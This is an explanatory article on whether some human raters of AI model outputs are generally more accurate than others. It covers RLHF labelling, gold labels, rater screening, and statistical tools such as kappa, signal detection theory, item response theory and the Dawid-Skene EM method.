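# Whether Some Raters of AI Outputs Are Generally More Accurate Than Others

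## The question and what would count as a general rating skill

Companies that build AI language models pay people, known as raters, to judge what the models write. Raters record which of two answers is better, whether a claim is right, or how good a summary is, and the companies use these records to train new models and evaluate existing ones. Some raters match the reference answers much more often than others. The reason could be a lasting ability that carries over from one kind of judgement to another, or something narrower, such as a knack for one task, more effort, or tastes shared with whoever wrote the reference answers.

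Suppose two raters, Ana and Ben, compare the same 100 pairs of chatbot answers. For each pair, their employer has a gold label, meaning the choice it treats as correct. Ana matches 85 of the gold labels and Ben matches 70, where tossing a coin would match about 50. The employer now needs someone to check medical summaries for mistakes and would like to choose Ana. But it knows only that Ana matched this answer key more often than Ben did, on these pairs, in this week. It would have to assume more to conclude that she is the better judge of chatbot answers, and more still to conclude that she will be the better judge of medical summaries.

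Employers act on scores like these. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had applicants label test items that its researchers had also labelled, and set a soft cut-off at 75% agreement (Coyne, 2026, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*). Of Ana and Ben, only Ana meets that cut-off.

### What raters produce and where it goes

A preference label records which of two or more outputs a rater judged better. A quality label gives a single output a score or category, such as 4 out of 5 or "correct". *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, describes a large current operation that collects such labels, in which OpenAI's contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and critique the replies. Each contractor first summarises what the user was trying to do and then scores several versions of the reply from one to seven, according to International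 Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*. The targets include fewer emojis and less sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. Contractors do little fact-checking and flag only obvious mistakes, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*.

Other rating work depends almost entirely on factual knowledge or on spotting danger. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) assembled 3,957 items from eight datasets to cover judgements that people overseeing AI have to make. Some items are factual questions. Others concern unsafe plans by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks as well as talk), signs of deception in a model's behaviour, or bias. Being good at noticing a patronising tone would not obviously help with any of these.

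The main use of preference labels in training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Coyne sets out its simplest form in four steps:

1. Raters rank different outputs of a model by some criterion, such as harmfulness.
2. Where several raters have judged the same output, the developer combines their labels, for instance by majority vote.
3. The developer uses the rankings to build a reward model, a second model that can score any output, including outputs no rater has seen.
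4. The developer adjusts the original model so that it produces outputs the reward model scores highly.

A newer method, direct preference optimization, trains on the labels without the last two steps. With either method, a rater's mistakes affect the model's behavior well beyond the answers that rater read. Scattered mistakes partly cancel when many people label the same material, but the model still learns mistakes that most raters share, such as favoring confident prose.

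Developers also use labels to evaluate models. A developer may measure how often raters prefer a new version to the old one, or what share of its answers they mark correct. Poor rating makes these measurements wrong even if nobody trains on the labels. For both training and evaluation, developers increasingly use a model judge, an AI model that does the rater's job. Coyne notes that this costs much less than human feedback. The question about Ana and Ben applies to model judges too, since a developer has to decide whether a model that rates one kind of output well will rate another kind well.

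Despite this dependence on human judgement, its cognitive and social properties are "strikingly under-examined", according to Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues in *AI alignment is a human problem*.

### Three claims in one question

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) considered debates in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person decides which one is telling the truth. They asked whether anyone could tell good judges from bad ones, whether a judge's ability in one domain would carry over to others, and whether training would help. They added that most of these questions apply to any method that learns goals from people, which includes ordinary rating.

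To say that Ana is generally the better rater is to make three claims at once.

*Raters differ by more than luck.* If Ana and Ben were equally good and every pair were equally hard, a gap of 15 or more in 100 pairs would occur about one time in seventy. For two raters chosen in advance, such a gap is strong evidence against luck. But an employer who tests fifty equally good raters and compares the highest and lowest scorers should expect a gap of nearly 20 points from luck alone. Researchers therefore estimate reliability, the share of the observed variation between raters that is not measurement noise.

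*The differences last.* A real gap between Ana and Ben could close within a month if Ben had been ill, or if Ana had known the guidelines unusually well just before the company rewrote them. Tom's Hardware reported that a Project Lily contractor complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. Irving and Askell took their model of a lasting difference from forecasting. In Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, some amateurs predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals, and these "superforecasters" kept their accuracy over years. If they had done better only by luck, their accuracy would have fallen back towards the average. Irving and Askell hoped that researchers might find, train or assemble "superjudges" in the same way.

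If rating skill is general, the raters who are more accurate on one task should also be more accurate on others. Ana could be more accurate than Ben at comparing chatbot answers every month for five years and still be less accurate at checking medical summaries.

Differences in accuracy between raters must be real before they can last or carry over to other tasks, but they can do either without the other. For example, a programmer may be permanently better at rating code but no better at rating anything else, while someone who has slept well may be temporarily better at rating everything.

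A general rating skill is an ability that makes the same raters more accurate across different rating tasks. A rater who leads on two batches of chatbot comparisons under the same guidelines has given little evidence of such a skill, because the batches are almost the same task. The evidence is stronger when the tasks have less in common in subject, form of label and who wrote the answer key. A rating skill can also be partly general. If Ana's 15-point lead shrinks to 5 points on an equally hard set of medical summaries, some of her advantage carries over, but most of it does not.

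### Four explanations of a high score

General skill would mean that Ana is better at the tasks that all rating involves: reading the whole answer, noticing what is missing, and checking the argument without being swayed by fluent prose. Irving and Askell distinguish this skill from knowledge. They point out that expertise often fails to transfer between domains, but that the ability to evaluate an argument might transfer even when expertise does not.

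The closest alternative to general skill is skill in one task. Perhaps most of the 100 pairs were answers about cooking, and Ana used to run a kitchen. She will continue to judge cooking answers well, but her experience will not help her judge the medical summaries. Practice with one interface or one set of guidelines can also give a rater an advantage that does not carry over to other work.

Two equally able raters can differ in accuracy because one makes less effort. Suppose Ben is exactly as good as Ana when he reads the answers, but clicks at random on 43 of the 100 pairs. He will then score about 70. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* reports that one contractor who has trained models for several firms admitted to paying "zero attention" and choosing at random, or else picking the worst output on purpose. *Cognitive Science*,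 a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention among the causes of human error. Near-random labels can also have causes other than carelessness. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites survey research in which people with no opinion on a question answer it anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. A conscientious rater with no real preference between two replies may do the same.

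The remaining explanation is shared taste. Suppose that in 70 of the 100 pairs one answer is plainly better, and both raters always pick it. In the other 30 the choice is a matter of taste, such as brevity against warmth. Ana agrees with the author of the key on 15 of these and Ben on none, which gives the same scores of 85 and 70. If someone with the opposite taste wrote the key, Ana would still score 85, but Ben would score 100.

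Raters can disagree about more than style. Hindustan Times' *Human gold standards are built, not given* describes a public-service chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the rules are right, while another fails it because a citizen who followed it would miss the deadline. Which reviewer is "accurate" depends on what the person who wrote the answer key thought the chatbot was for. Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar point about the word "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each rater could give the same answers if tested again, so a consistency check would not detect the difference.

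Whether shared taste is a fault in the score depends on the purpose of the labels. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters, who may extend the designers' own judgements, supply evidence about some independent fact, or have authority of their own as representatives of the public. The InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, so for them a rater who shared their taste was a good rater. If the labels are supposed to track whether a medical claim is true, shared taste distorts the score. If raters speak for the public, an answer key written by the company is the wrong test.

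The explanations lead to different expectations about what happens to Ana's lead when the employer changes the task, the incentives or the key.

| Source of Ana's lead | On unrelated tasks | When accuracy earns a bonus | With a new key by another competent author |
|---|---|---|---|
| General skill | The lead remains | The lead remains | The lead remains |
| Skill in one task | The lead shrinks or vanishes, and Ben may overtake her | The lead remains | The lead remains |
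| Effort and attention | The lead remains while pay and supervision stay the same | The lead shrinks as Ben starts to try | The lead remains |
| Shared taste | The lead remains only where the same taste shaped the key | Little changes, unless Ben can learn the author's taste | The lead shrinks or reverses |

The column for unrelated tasks, which most people would look at, cannot settle the question alone. Careful people tend to be careful everywhere, so differences in effort can make scores correlate across tasks just as a general skill would. Differences in taste can do the same if one company wrote all the answer keys, since some raters will share that company's taste more than others. A convincing test has to vary incentives and keys as well as tasks. When one rater outscores another, the lead will often include a few points each from skill, effort and taste.

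Whether Ana is more able than Ben or only more diligent matters to an employer that wants to improve Ben's labels or change working conditions. Otherwise, Ana's labels are equally good either way. If effort explains the gap between their scores, the employer can raise Ben's score with better pay or closer checks, and Ana's may fall when the checks stop. If ability explains it, the employer has to choose its raters well or train them.

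None of the comparisons in the table would detect a rater who secretly passes each item to a strong chatbot. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several contractors had lost their jobs for having an AI do their rating. Such a rater could stay ahead of others across tasks, bonuses and answer keys, and so appear to have a general skill that is really the chatbot's. Only a supervised test would distinguish this rater from a skilled one.

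### One entrance test or many

Firms that supply raters already act on different answers. Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants, uses something close to a single entrance test. Laeber (2025), in *How Prolific is building an AI research community*, describes a general exam in verbal comprehension, pattern recognition and problem solving, followed by an assessment in reasoning, fact-checking and structured writing. Candidates must do well on every part of that assessment, and Laeber writes that those who do "can handle whatever tasks researchers throw at them". According to Prolific's *AI taskers* help page, those who pass get access to a range of AI studies. Shi and colleagues recruited their 416 raters from this pool, so the raters had the same qualification whether they judged factual answers, unsafe plans or deceptive models.

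Mindrift's *Show off your skills* describes a narrower practice, in which contributors take an assessment in their own domain before joining a project. Outlier combines the two approaches. Its *Frequently asked questions* mention general skill screenings, followed by a further round of onboarding that varies by project.

If rating skill is general, a single test is cheap and fair, and testing again for every project wastes money. If it is not, a single test admits people who will do badly at some of the work and rejects others who would have done it well. The same applies to weighting raters. AISI asks whether training should give less weight to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. A developer who works out such weights on one task and reuses them on another assumes that the differences between raters carry over.

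Each separate test needs gold labels, so somebody must already know the right answers. Nobody knows the answers to the questions Irving and Askell cared about most, because no independent source can settle them. An employer choosing raters for that kind of work can only test them on something else and rely on the ability carrying over.

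## Gold labels and scores of accuracy

A gold label can rest on a fact that anyone can check, expert judgment, the opinion of the researchers running the project, or a majority vote of the raters themselves. Labels later in this list are usually cheaper and easier to get, but matching them is weaker evidence that a rater is right.

### Where gold labels come from

The strongest gold labels do not depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests. An employer can also create items with such labels by planting mistakes. For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), OpenAI had contractors write some answers that were clearly wrong but would take readers a long time to see through. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, tested undergraduate recruits by having them judge ten science questions. Five were sound, and five had factual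 errors, ambiguous wording or unrealistic difficulty. Recruits had to judge eight correctly to pass, which someone guessing would manage about one time in eighteen. Scores on such items measure how well a rater finds mistakes. However, two people could disagree about whether a question is unrealistically hard, and a rater who finds planted mistakes may still miss the kind that models make on their own.

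When nobody can check the answer directly, experts can label each item separately and then settle their differences. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Annotates in NLP?* to record how research papers describe their human raters. Two people labelled each rating task, discussed their disagreements, and called in a third person when they could not agree. Before discussion, pairs of labellers gave the same label 79% of the time. The work cost about €6,300 in staff time for 72 tasks, which helps to explain why few employers do it on a large scale. When raters are scored against an answer key made this way, a skilled rater is one who can reach alone the answers that experts reached after discussion. The key will also contain any mistake that all the experts made.

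Many projects use their own researchers' labels as gold labels, so a rater's accuracy score measures how well the rater predicts the researchers' choices. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's researchers scored contractors by how often they preferred the same summary as a researcher. On the comparisons that researchers had labelled most, contractors matched researchers 77% of the time, give or take 2 points, and researchers matched one another 73% of the time, give or take 4. Agreement among researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest, and reached about 95% where they had discussed the comparisons. Discussion may have corrected mistakes, or it may have led the researchers to adopt the same preferences.

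When the gold label is a majority vote, raters count as accurate if they usually agree with the majority. Voting does remove some careless mistakes. In the same OpenAI study, taking the most common label from three contractors raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. But a rater who notices an error that everyone else has missed is marked wrong. *LLMEval* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used an average instead of a vote. It counted scores as correct if they fell within one standard deviation of the mean, which gave raters more leeway on items that divided opinion. By this measure, the model judge GPT-4 was right 90.8% of the time when awarding stars, and the on-site human raters were right 89.2% of the time. Both figures are somewhat inflated because the mean included the raters' own scores, including GPT-4's.

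Researchers often clean up a consensus key by discarding disputed items. *BenchPreS* (2026), which tests whether models know when to apply a user's stored preferences, kept only items on which all three raters agreed. *Omni-Reward* (2025) dropped 15% of its samples because raters could not agree which output was better. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) chose four test questions for new raters from items with very high agreement. Discarding disputed items protects raters from unfair marking, but it also makes the test easier. Raters who are unusually good at close calls cannot show it, and statistical models that estimate item difficulty cannot help if the difficult items are gone.

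### What accuracy means for different purposes

The right answer key also depends on which of Coyne's three roles the raters have. When raters extend the designers' judgement (the extension model), the designers may overrule any label they dislike. A rater who departs from the designers' key is mistaken by definition.

When labels are evidence about a fact and a rater disagrees with the key, either the rater or the key may be wrong. Coyne's example is whether a model has given the correct dose of a medicine, which the designers know no more about than the raters do. If an engineer wrote the key and the rater is a pharmacist, the employer should probably recheck the key before marking the pharmacist down.

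Labels can also show what a community thinks, such as whether people find a song lyric offensive. If 60% of them do, a rater who is not offended has reported a real minority view, and marking it wrong would distort the result. Coyne therefore advises against using gold labels or agreement between raters to check such labels. A rater could still be accurate in a different sense, by predicting that about 60% of people find the lyric offensive.

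Under the authority model, raters decide the matter, much like members of a small legislature. Coyne would use this model for politically disputed questions, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election. An employer can sensibly ask whether these raters represent the public and whether they read the material, but not whether one of them voted accurately.

Real instructions often mix these purposes. Under one guide for OpenAI's contractors, which Cox obtained, replies should grasp the user's intent, give accurate help and sound "appropriately warm". Accuracy is a question of fact, but the right amount of warmth is largely up to OpenAI. A single score from one to seven combines the two, so a rater who disagrees with the key may have missed an error or may just prefer a cooler tone. Coyne recommends collecting a separate label for each quality, which could show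 an employer that a rater is excellent at checking facts but poor at judging house style.

### How laboratories have screened raters

OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes, mostly tested whether applicants thought like the researchers. It had four parts:

1. Applicants flagged sensitive text, meaning anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, and the researchers compared their flags with their own.
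2. Applicants ranked several model outputs by overall quality, and the researchers again compared the results with their own.
3. Applicants wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from one to seven.
4. Applicants named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

The 75% cut-off applied to each of the first two parts, and the third had a soft cut-off, an average of six out of seven. The researchers made the final choice by their own judgement, partly because they wanted a team that could cover many groups.

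The researchers told raters to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A rater who missed the change would have become less accurate, even though their ability was the same.

According to Coyne, in 2022 Anthropic let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. It did not filter raters by agreement, though it banned a few whose work was very poor.

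Since then, laboratories have published much less about how they screen raters. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers collect such data, found nothing further from OpenAI on how it chose raters for GPT-4 and later work. More is known about the companies that supply raters. Mercor, whose clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic, starts with a video interview conducted by an AI, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* reports that AI interviewers in this industry assess technical depth, cadence, pacing and the number of "ums", and that Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants. An interview can show that someone knows a subject and speaks fluently, but it does not check the applicant's labels against an answer key. An employer who relies on it has to assume that people who interview well will also rate accurately.

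*PLLuM* (2025), which presents a family of Polish language models, describes a selection process closer to OpenAI's older method. The developers selected outside raters from 70 applications. Candidates rated and ranked 100 samples with gold labels, and only those who agreed with the experts often enough went on to the actual rating work. The developers also considered how clearly candidates justified their choices.

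Checks on raters already at work often don't need gold labels. OpenAI's project on self-critiquing models gave about 5% of its tasks to ten contractors each and looked at how far their rankings agreed. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) used a model judge to read every rater's written explanations and flag poor ones. People then reviewed the raters with many flags and removed all the labels from any whose work was indeed poor. Reviewing explanations this way catches raters who are not trying, but not those who explain a wrong choice carefully.

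Readers of published studies often cannot tell how good the raters were. Kunilovskaya and colleagues examined 2,667 rating tasks in 1,603 language-technology papers from 2018 to 2025. The papers reported training the raters for only 19% of the tasks and published guidelines for 34%. Papers that used raters to evaluate models gave less detail than papers that used raters to build datasets.

### Percent correct, kappa, sensitivity and criterion

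The simplest score of a rater's accuracy is percent correct, the share of the rater's labels that match the gold labels. It can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. If 90% of answers are good, a rater who approves every answer without reading it scores 90%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

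Chance agreement is the share of items that the rater gives a label multiplied by the share that the key gives it, summed over all labels. For the rater who approves everything, this is 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9. Observed agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is 0. A rater who always matches the key has a kappa of 1. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, and several of their categories had high percent agreement but a low alpha because one label dominated.

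Percent correct and kappa both mix a rater's ability to tell good answers from bad with any leaning towards one label. For example, two hypothetical raters, Carla and Dev, are flagging bad answers. Carla catches 95% of the bad answers but also wrongly flags 45% of the good ones. Dev catches 75% and wrongly flags 25%. With equal numbers of good and bad answers, each is 75% correct and has a kappa of 0.5, even though Carla flags more answers.

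Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, treats each answer as giving the rater an impression of how bad it is. Good and bad answers produce two overlapping bell curves of impressions, and the rater flags everything beyond some point. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the point where the rater starts flagging, measured from midway between the centres. If H is the share of bad answers that the rater catches and F is the share of good answers wrongly flagged, then:

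d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.95) is 1.645. Carla's d′ is 1.645 − (−0.126), or about 1.77. Dev's is 0.674 − (−0.674), or about 1.35. Carla is better at telling good answers from bad ones, but her criterion of −0.76 means she flags too readily for this mix of answers, while Dev's criterion of 0 is neutral. If Carla kept her sensitivity and moved her criterion to 0, she would be about 81% correct. An employer who looked only at percent correct would not know that telling her to flag less might make her clearly the better rater.

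The mix of answers changes the other scores even if neither rater changes at all.

| Share of answers that are bad | Carla, percent correct | Carla, kappa | Dev, percent correct | Dev, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 0.18 | 75% | 0.26 |
| 50% | 75% | 0.50 | 75% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 91% | 0.50 | 75% | 0.26 |

So someone who compared raters across two projects by percent correct could mistake a change in the material for a change in skill. Sensitivity and criterion avoid this problem as long as the bell curves describe the raters' impressions fairly well. If impressions of bad answers vary much more than impressions of good ones, d′ will change when a rater becomes stricter. Carla's higher d′ also doesn't make her the better choice for every job. Someone screening medical summaries may accept her false alarms, while someone paying an expert to recheck every flagged answer may prefer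 Dev.

The same method works for preference labels, where the leaning might be a habit of choosing the answer on the left. Researchers divide d′ by √2 for these labels because seeing both answers at once makes the choice easier.

### When several ratings are reasonable

All of these scores assume one correct label for each item. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied what happens when that is false. A comment may be toxic on one reasonable reading and harmless on another, and a rater who sees both readings but may give only one label must somehow choose between them.

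Suppose 100 people must label such a comment "toxic" or "not toxic", and 30 choose "toxic". All 100 may be sure of their answers, or 60 of the other 70 may think "toxic" is also reasonable, which would bring the total who accept that label to 90. A website that wants to remove anything a reasonable reader could call toxic needs to know which is the case, but it cannot tell from forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues proved that this information can be recovered only if the task tells raters what to do when more than one label fits, for instance to choose "maybe".

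They then tested the practical effect with eight commercial AI models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They asked the models both for a single label (a forced choice) and for every label that could reasonably apply. The human data contained only single labels, so they modelled the sets of labels that people would have accepted, under a range of assumptions. Choosing a judge by its agreement with people's forced choices gave results up to 30% worse than choosing it by agreement on the sets. In their toxicity example, the judge that ranked first on forced choices made decisions 30% less consistent with people's than the best judge, which had ranked seventh of eight on forced choices.

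The 30% is the loss from picking the wrong model out of eight, under assumptions about people that nobody had checked directly. It does not estimate how much forced choices distort human raters' scores. They can still do so, because two raters who agree completely about which labels are reasonable can get different scores if only one breaks ties the way the key's author does. A rater who always breaks ties towards "toxic" will appear to lean towards that label, while one who breaks them haphazardly will appear to have poor sensitivity.

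An employer can reduce the problem by defining a "tie" or "maybe" option, or by asking for every acceptable label on part of the material. In the experiments, 100 items labelled both ways were enough to choose model judges almost as well as the full data did. An employer who applied this to people would give credit for any label that the writers of the key accept, but very ambiguous items would then no longer separate good raters from bad ones.

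### Errors in the gold labels

Some gold labels are simply wrong. If a yes-or-no key is right 90% of the time, a perfect rater scores only 90%. More generally, if a rater is right with probability *a*, the key is right with probability *g*, and their mistakes are unrelated, then:

expected score = *ag* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *g*)

The second term covers items where the rater and the key match because both are wrong. With this 90% key, a rater who is right 95% of the time scores 86%, and one who is right 75% of the time scores 70%. The better rater still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16. A pass mark of 75% also becomes stricter, because a rater needs a true accuracy of about 81% to reach it.

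OpenAI's summary comparisons suggest how much errors in gold labels could lower a rater's score. The researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. If their disagreements came entirely from unrelated mistakes about a real fact, each researcher would be right about 84% of the time, and a perfect rater would match a given researcher on only 84% of comparisons. The contractors, who agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, would be right about 90% of the time. This doesn't establish that the contractors were more accurate than the researchers, because the margins of error overlap and some of the disagreement must have been a matter of taste. But it shows that the contractors scored below 100% partly because of the researchers' own judgments.

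Mistakes that the rater shares with the key, by contrast, raise the score. Imagine 100 pairs of answers in which the longer answer is better in 60 and the shorter in 40. The key's author favors length and wrongly prefers the longer answer in 20 of those 40 pairs. A rater who always picks the longer answer without reading is right about 60 pairs but matches the key on 80. A careful reader who is right 90% of the time, and whose mistakes have nothing to do with length, matches it on about 74, so an employer who hired by score would choose the less accurate rater.

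Raters often prefer longer answers. Zhang and colleagues looked at pairs in which one answer was at least 300 characters longer. GPT-4 chose the longer one 79% of the time and people 51%, which the researchers took as a sign of stronger bias in GPT-4. But people called 40% of these pairs a draw, and GPT-4 only 8%. When they did pick a winner, both chose the longer answer about 85% of the time. Some of those longer answers were no doubt better, so the figures do not measure how much of this preference was bias. Still, preferring longer answers would raise a rater's score against an answer key built from either set of labels.

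To look for raters who judge by length alone, an employer can add pairs in which the longer answer contains a planted mistake. These raters will get nearly all of those pairs wrong.

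## Estimating skill when items differ in difficulty or have no gold label

Percent correct, kappa and sensitivity compare raters fairly only if the raters judged similar material, and in large projects they often do not. Suppose Ana rates long answers with well-hidden mistakes, while Ben rates short answers with obvious ones. If both match 73% of the gold labels, Ana is presumably the better rater, but the scores do not show by how much. Schools have the same problem when pupils sit different exam papers. Test designers handle it with item response theory, a family of statistical models that simultaneously estimate each question's difficulty and each pupil's ability.

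### Ability and difficulty on one scale

The simplest of these models, which Georg Rasch published in 1960, places raters and items on a single scale:

probability of a correct label = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A rater whose ability equals an item's difficulty has an even chance of labelling it correctly. A rater with an ability of 1 gets 73% of items right at difficulty 0 but only 27% at difficulty 2. If Ana and Ben both score 73%, but Ana's items all have difficulty 0 and Ben's all have difficulty −1, then Ana's estimated ability is 1 and Ben's is 0. Ben would score 50% on Ana's items.

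The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty changes nothing. If Ana and Ben share no items, and nobody else rates items from both batches, we cannot tell whether a higher score comes from a better rater or an easier batch. A third rater could settle this by rating a sample from each batch. If that rater scores 73% on Ana's items and 88% on Ben's, Ana's are harder by 1.

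*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) describes two standard extensions. The first gives each item a discrimination, a number that multiplies the gap between a rater's ability and the item's difficulty. On an item of difficulty 0 with a discrimination of 2, raters with abilities of 1 and −1 have an 88% and a 12% chance of being right. With a discrimination of 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%. Able raters do little better than weak ones on an item with low discrimination, which can be a sign that the item is ambiguous or its gold label is wrong.

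The second extension accounts for guessing by setting a floor on the chance of a correct answer. With a floor of 50%, a rater of ability 1 has a 63% chance of judging an item of difficulty 2 correctly, compared with 27% under the Rasch model. This suits yes-or-no items on which raters who don't know the answer guess at random. It doesn't suit fluent falsehoods that fool most readers, because raters will be right less than half the time.

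Items near a rater's level are the most informative about ability. Two raters with abilities of 0 and 1 differ by about 24 percentage points in their chance of judging an item of difficulty 0.5 correctly, but by only about one point on an item of difficulty −4 or 5. *Treating Crowdsourcing as Examination* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2022) therefore estimates ability mainly from items of medium difficulty. An employer who plants only obvious mistakes will catch raters who are not reading, but will learn little about which of the others is best.

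### Harsh and lenient raters

Scores such as 4 out of 5 bring in severity, a rater's tendency to score lower than others whatever the output. The many-facet Rasch model estimates it alongside the quality of each output:

log(chance of score *k* / chance of score *k* − 1) = quality − difficulty of the dimension − severity − threshold for *k*

A dimension is a quality such as coherence or factual accuracy, and high scores may be harder to get on one dimension than on another. The threshold is the extra difficulty of moving up to score *k*. Each rater can have their own thresholds, which show whether they avoid the ends of the scale.

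Suppose a rater with a severity of 0 is equally likely to give a summary a 5 or a 6. A rater with the same thresholds but a severity of 1 is about 2.7 times as likely to give it a 5 as a 6. The harsher rater is not necessarily less accurate. If they put the summaries in the right order, an employer who knows their severity can correct for it.

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the model to 6,312 ratings from OpenAI's summarisation project. Fifteen raters had scored news article summaries from one to seven for coherence, factual accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 17 versions of AI models, human writers, and a rule that copied the first three sentences of the article.

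Among the AI models, T5 had the highest average score. After the adjustment, two OpenAI models trained with human feedback ranked above T5 and the human writers. Severe raters had scored one of these two models, lowering its average.

The new ranking is less certain than the finding that raters differ in severity. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish could not get estimates from a single model covering all 19 sources, so they fitted a separate model to each source. Separate fits do not automatically share a zero point, and many summaries had only one rater. The researchers call the results a proof of concept.

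In their data, most raters gave many sevens, especially for accuracy and coherence. Raters 4, 10 and 12 did not, and the model estimated all three to be relatively severe. They may have been harsh, or they may have noticed faults that the other raters missed. The model would give much the same estimate in either case, because it measures severity relative to the other raters.

### Estimating skill without gold labels

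The right-or-wrong items so far have had gold labels. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each observer's errors when nobody knows the truth. In their example, anaesthetists read forms about 45 patients and rated their health before surgery on a four-point scale (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023, *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*).

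Dawid and Skene's model describes each rater by an error matrix, a table whose rows show how often the rater gives each label to items of each true category. Carla catches 95% of bad answers and wrongly flags 45% of good ones, so her row for bad answers is 95% "bad" and 5% "good", and her row for good answers is 45% "bad" and 55% "good". The matrix shows both how well she distinguishes good answers from bad ones and which label she tends to favor.

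The estimation alternates between the labels and the raters:

1. Make a first guess at the true label of every item, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as gold labels, and estimate each rater's error matrix and how common each category is.
3. Use those estimates to work out how probable each possible label is for each item, given who chose what.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing. From now on, an item that is 80% likely to be bad counts as 0.8 of a bad item and 0.2 of a good one.

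Statisticians call this procedure expectation maximisation, or EM, and Dawid and Skene described it as "slow but sure". If raters make their mistakes independently, only the truth makes them agree more often than chance, so the pattern of who agrees with whom contains information about who is accurate. This is why EM can estimate the labels and the raters' accuracy from each other without being circular.

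For yes-or-no items, step 3 can reduce to a weighted vote. This happens when both categories are equally common and each rater is equally accurate on both. The weight of a vote is then the rater's log-odds of being right:

weight = log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

A rater who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. If three 60% raters give the same answer and the 90% rater disagrees, the three have a combined weight of only 1.22, so the 90% rater's answer is chosen. It has a 73% chance of being right. Six 60% raters would have to agree to outweigh the 90% rater. A rater who is right half the time has a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so that rater's "yes" counts as evidence for "no".

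Suppose Ana, Ben and a new colleague, Eli, label the same 100 answers as correct or incorrect without an answer key. At least two of them agree on every answer. Ana is in the majority on 95% of the answers, Ben on 90% and Eli on 75%, and step 2 uses these percentages as their accuracies. The table gives the chance that the majority is right after the first round, and again once the estimates stop changing.

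| Who agreed | Answers | Majority right, first round | Majority right, final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 60 | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Ana and Ben, against Eli | 25 | 98% | 99% |
| Ana and Eli, against Ben | 10 | 86% | 96% |
| Ben and Eli, against Ana | 5 | 59% | 21% |

The final estimated accuracies are 98% for Ana, 86% for Ben and 71% for Eli. The procedure finally chooses Ana's label on the five answers where Ben and Eli outvoted her. Ben and Eli each agree with Ana more often than with each other, as expected if Ana were usually right and the other two made separate mistakes.

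With little data, EM can estimate a rater's accuracy as exactly 0% or 100%. A rater estimated at 100% would have infinite weight and could overrule any number of colleagues. Pullin and colleagues avoid this by adding weak prior information, roughly equivalent to eight imaginary ratings per category, 60% of them correct. A rater with a short, perfect record then gets an estimate that is high but below 100%.

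*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies error matrices to preference labels, where the categories are a win for either answer or a tie. Each rater's reliability score is the average of their rates of correct labelling across the categories, and the method leaves comparisons it estimates to be ties out of the training data. According to the paper, the scores take the difficulty of the comparisons into account, but they can do so only partly, because a rater who happened to receive close comparisons will still look less reliable. If a comparison ends up at 50–50 between two answers, a rater who chose either one gets about half credit, whereas a rater with clear-cut comparisons can get nearly full credit for each.

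### Adding difficulty when the answers are unknown

In 2009, Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, combined the two approaches. Their model, GLAD, estimates the true labels, the ability of each rater and the difficulty of each item together:

probability of a correct label = 1 / (1 + exp(−ability × easiness))

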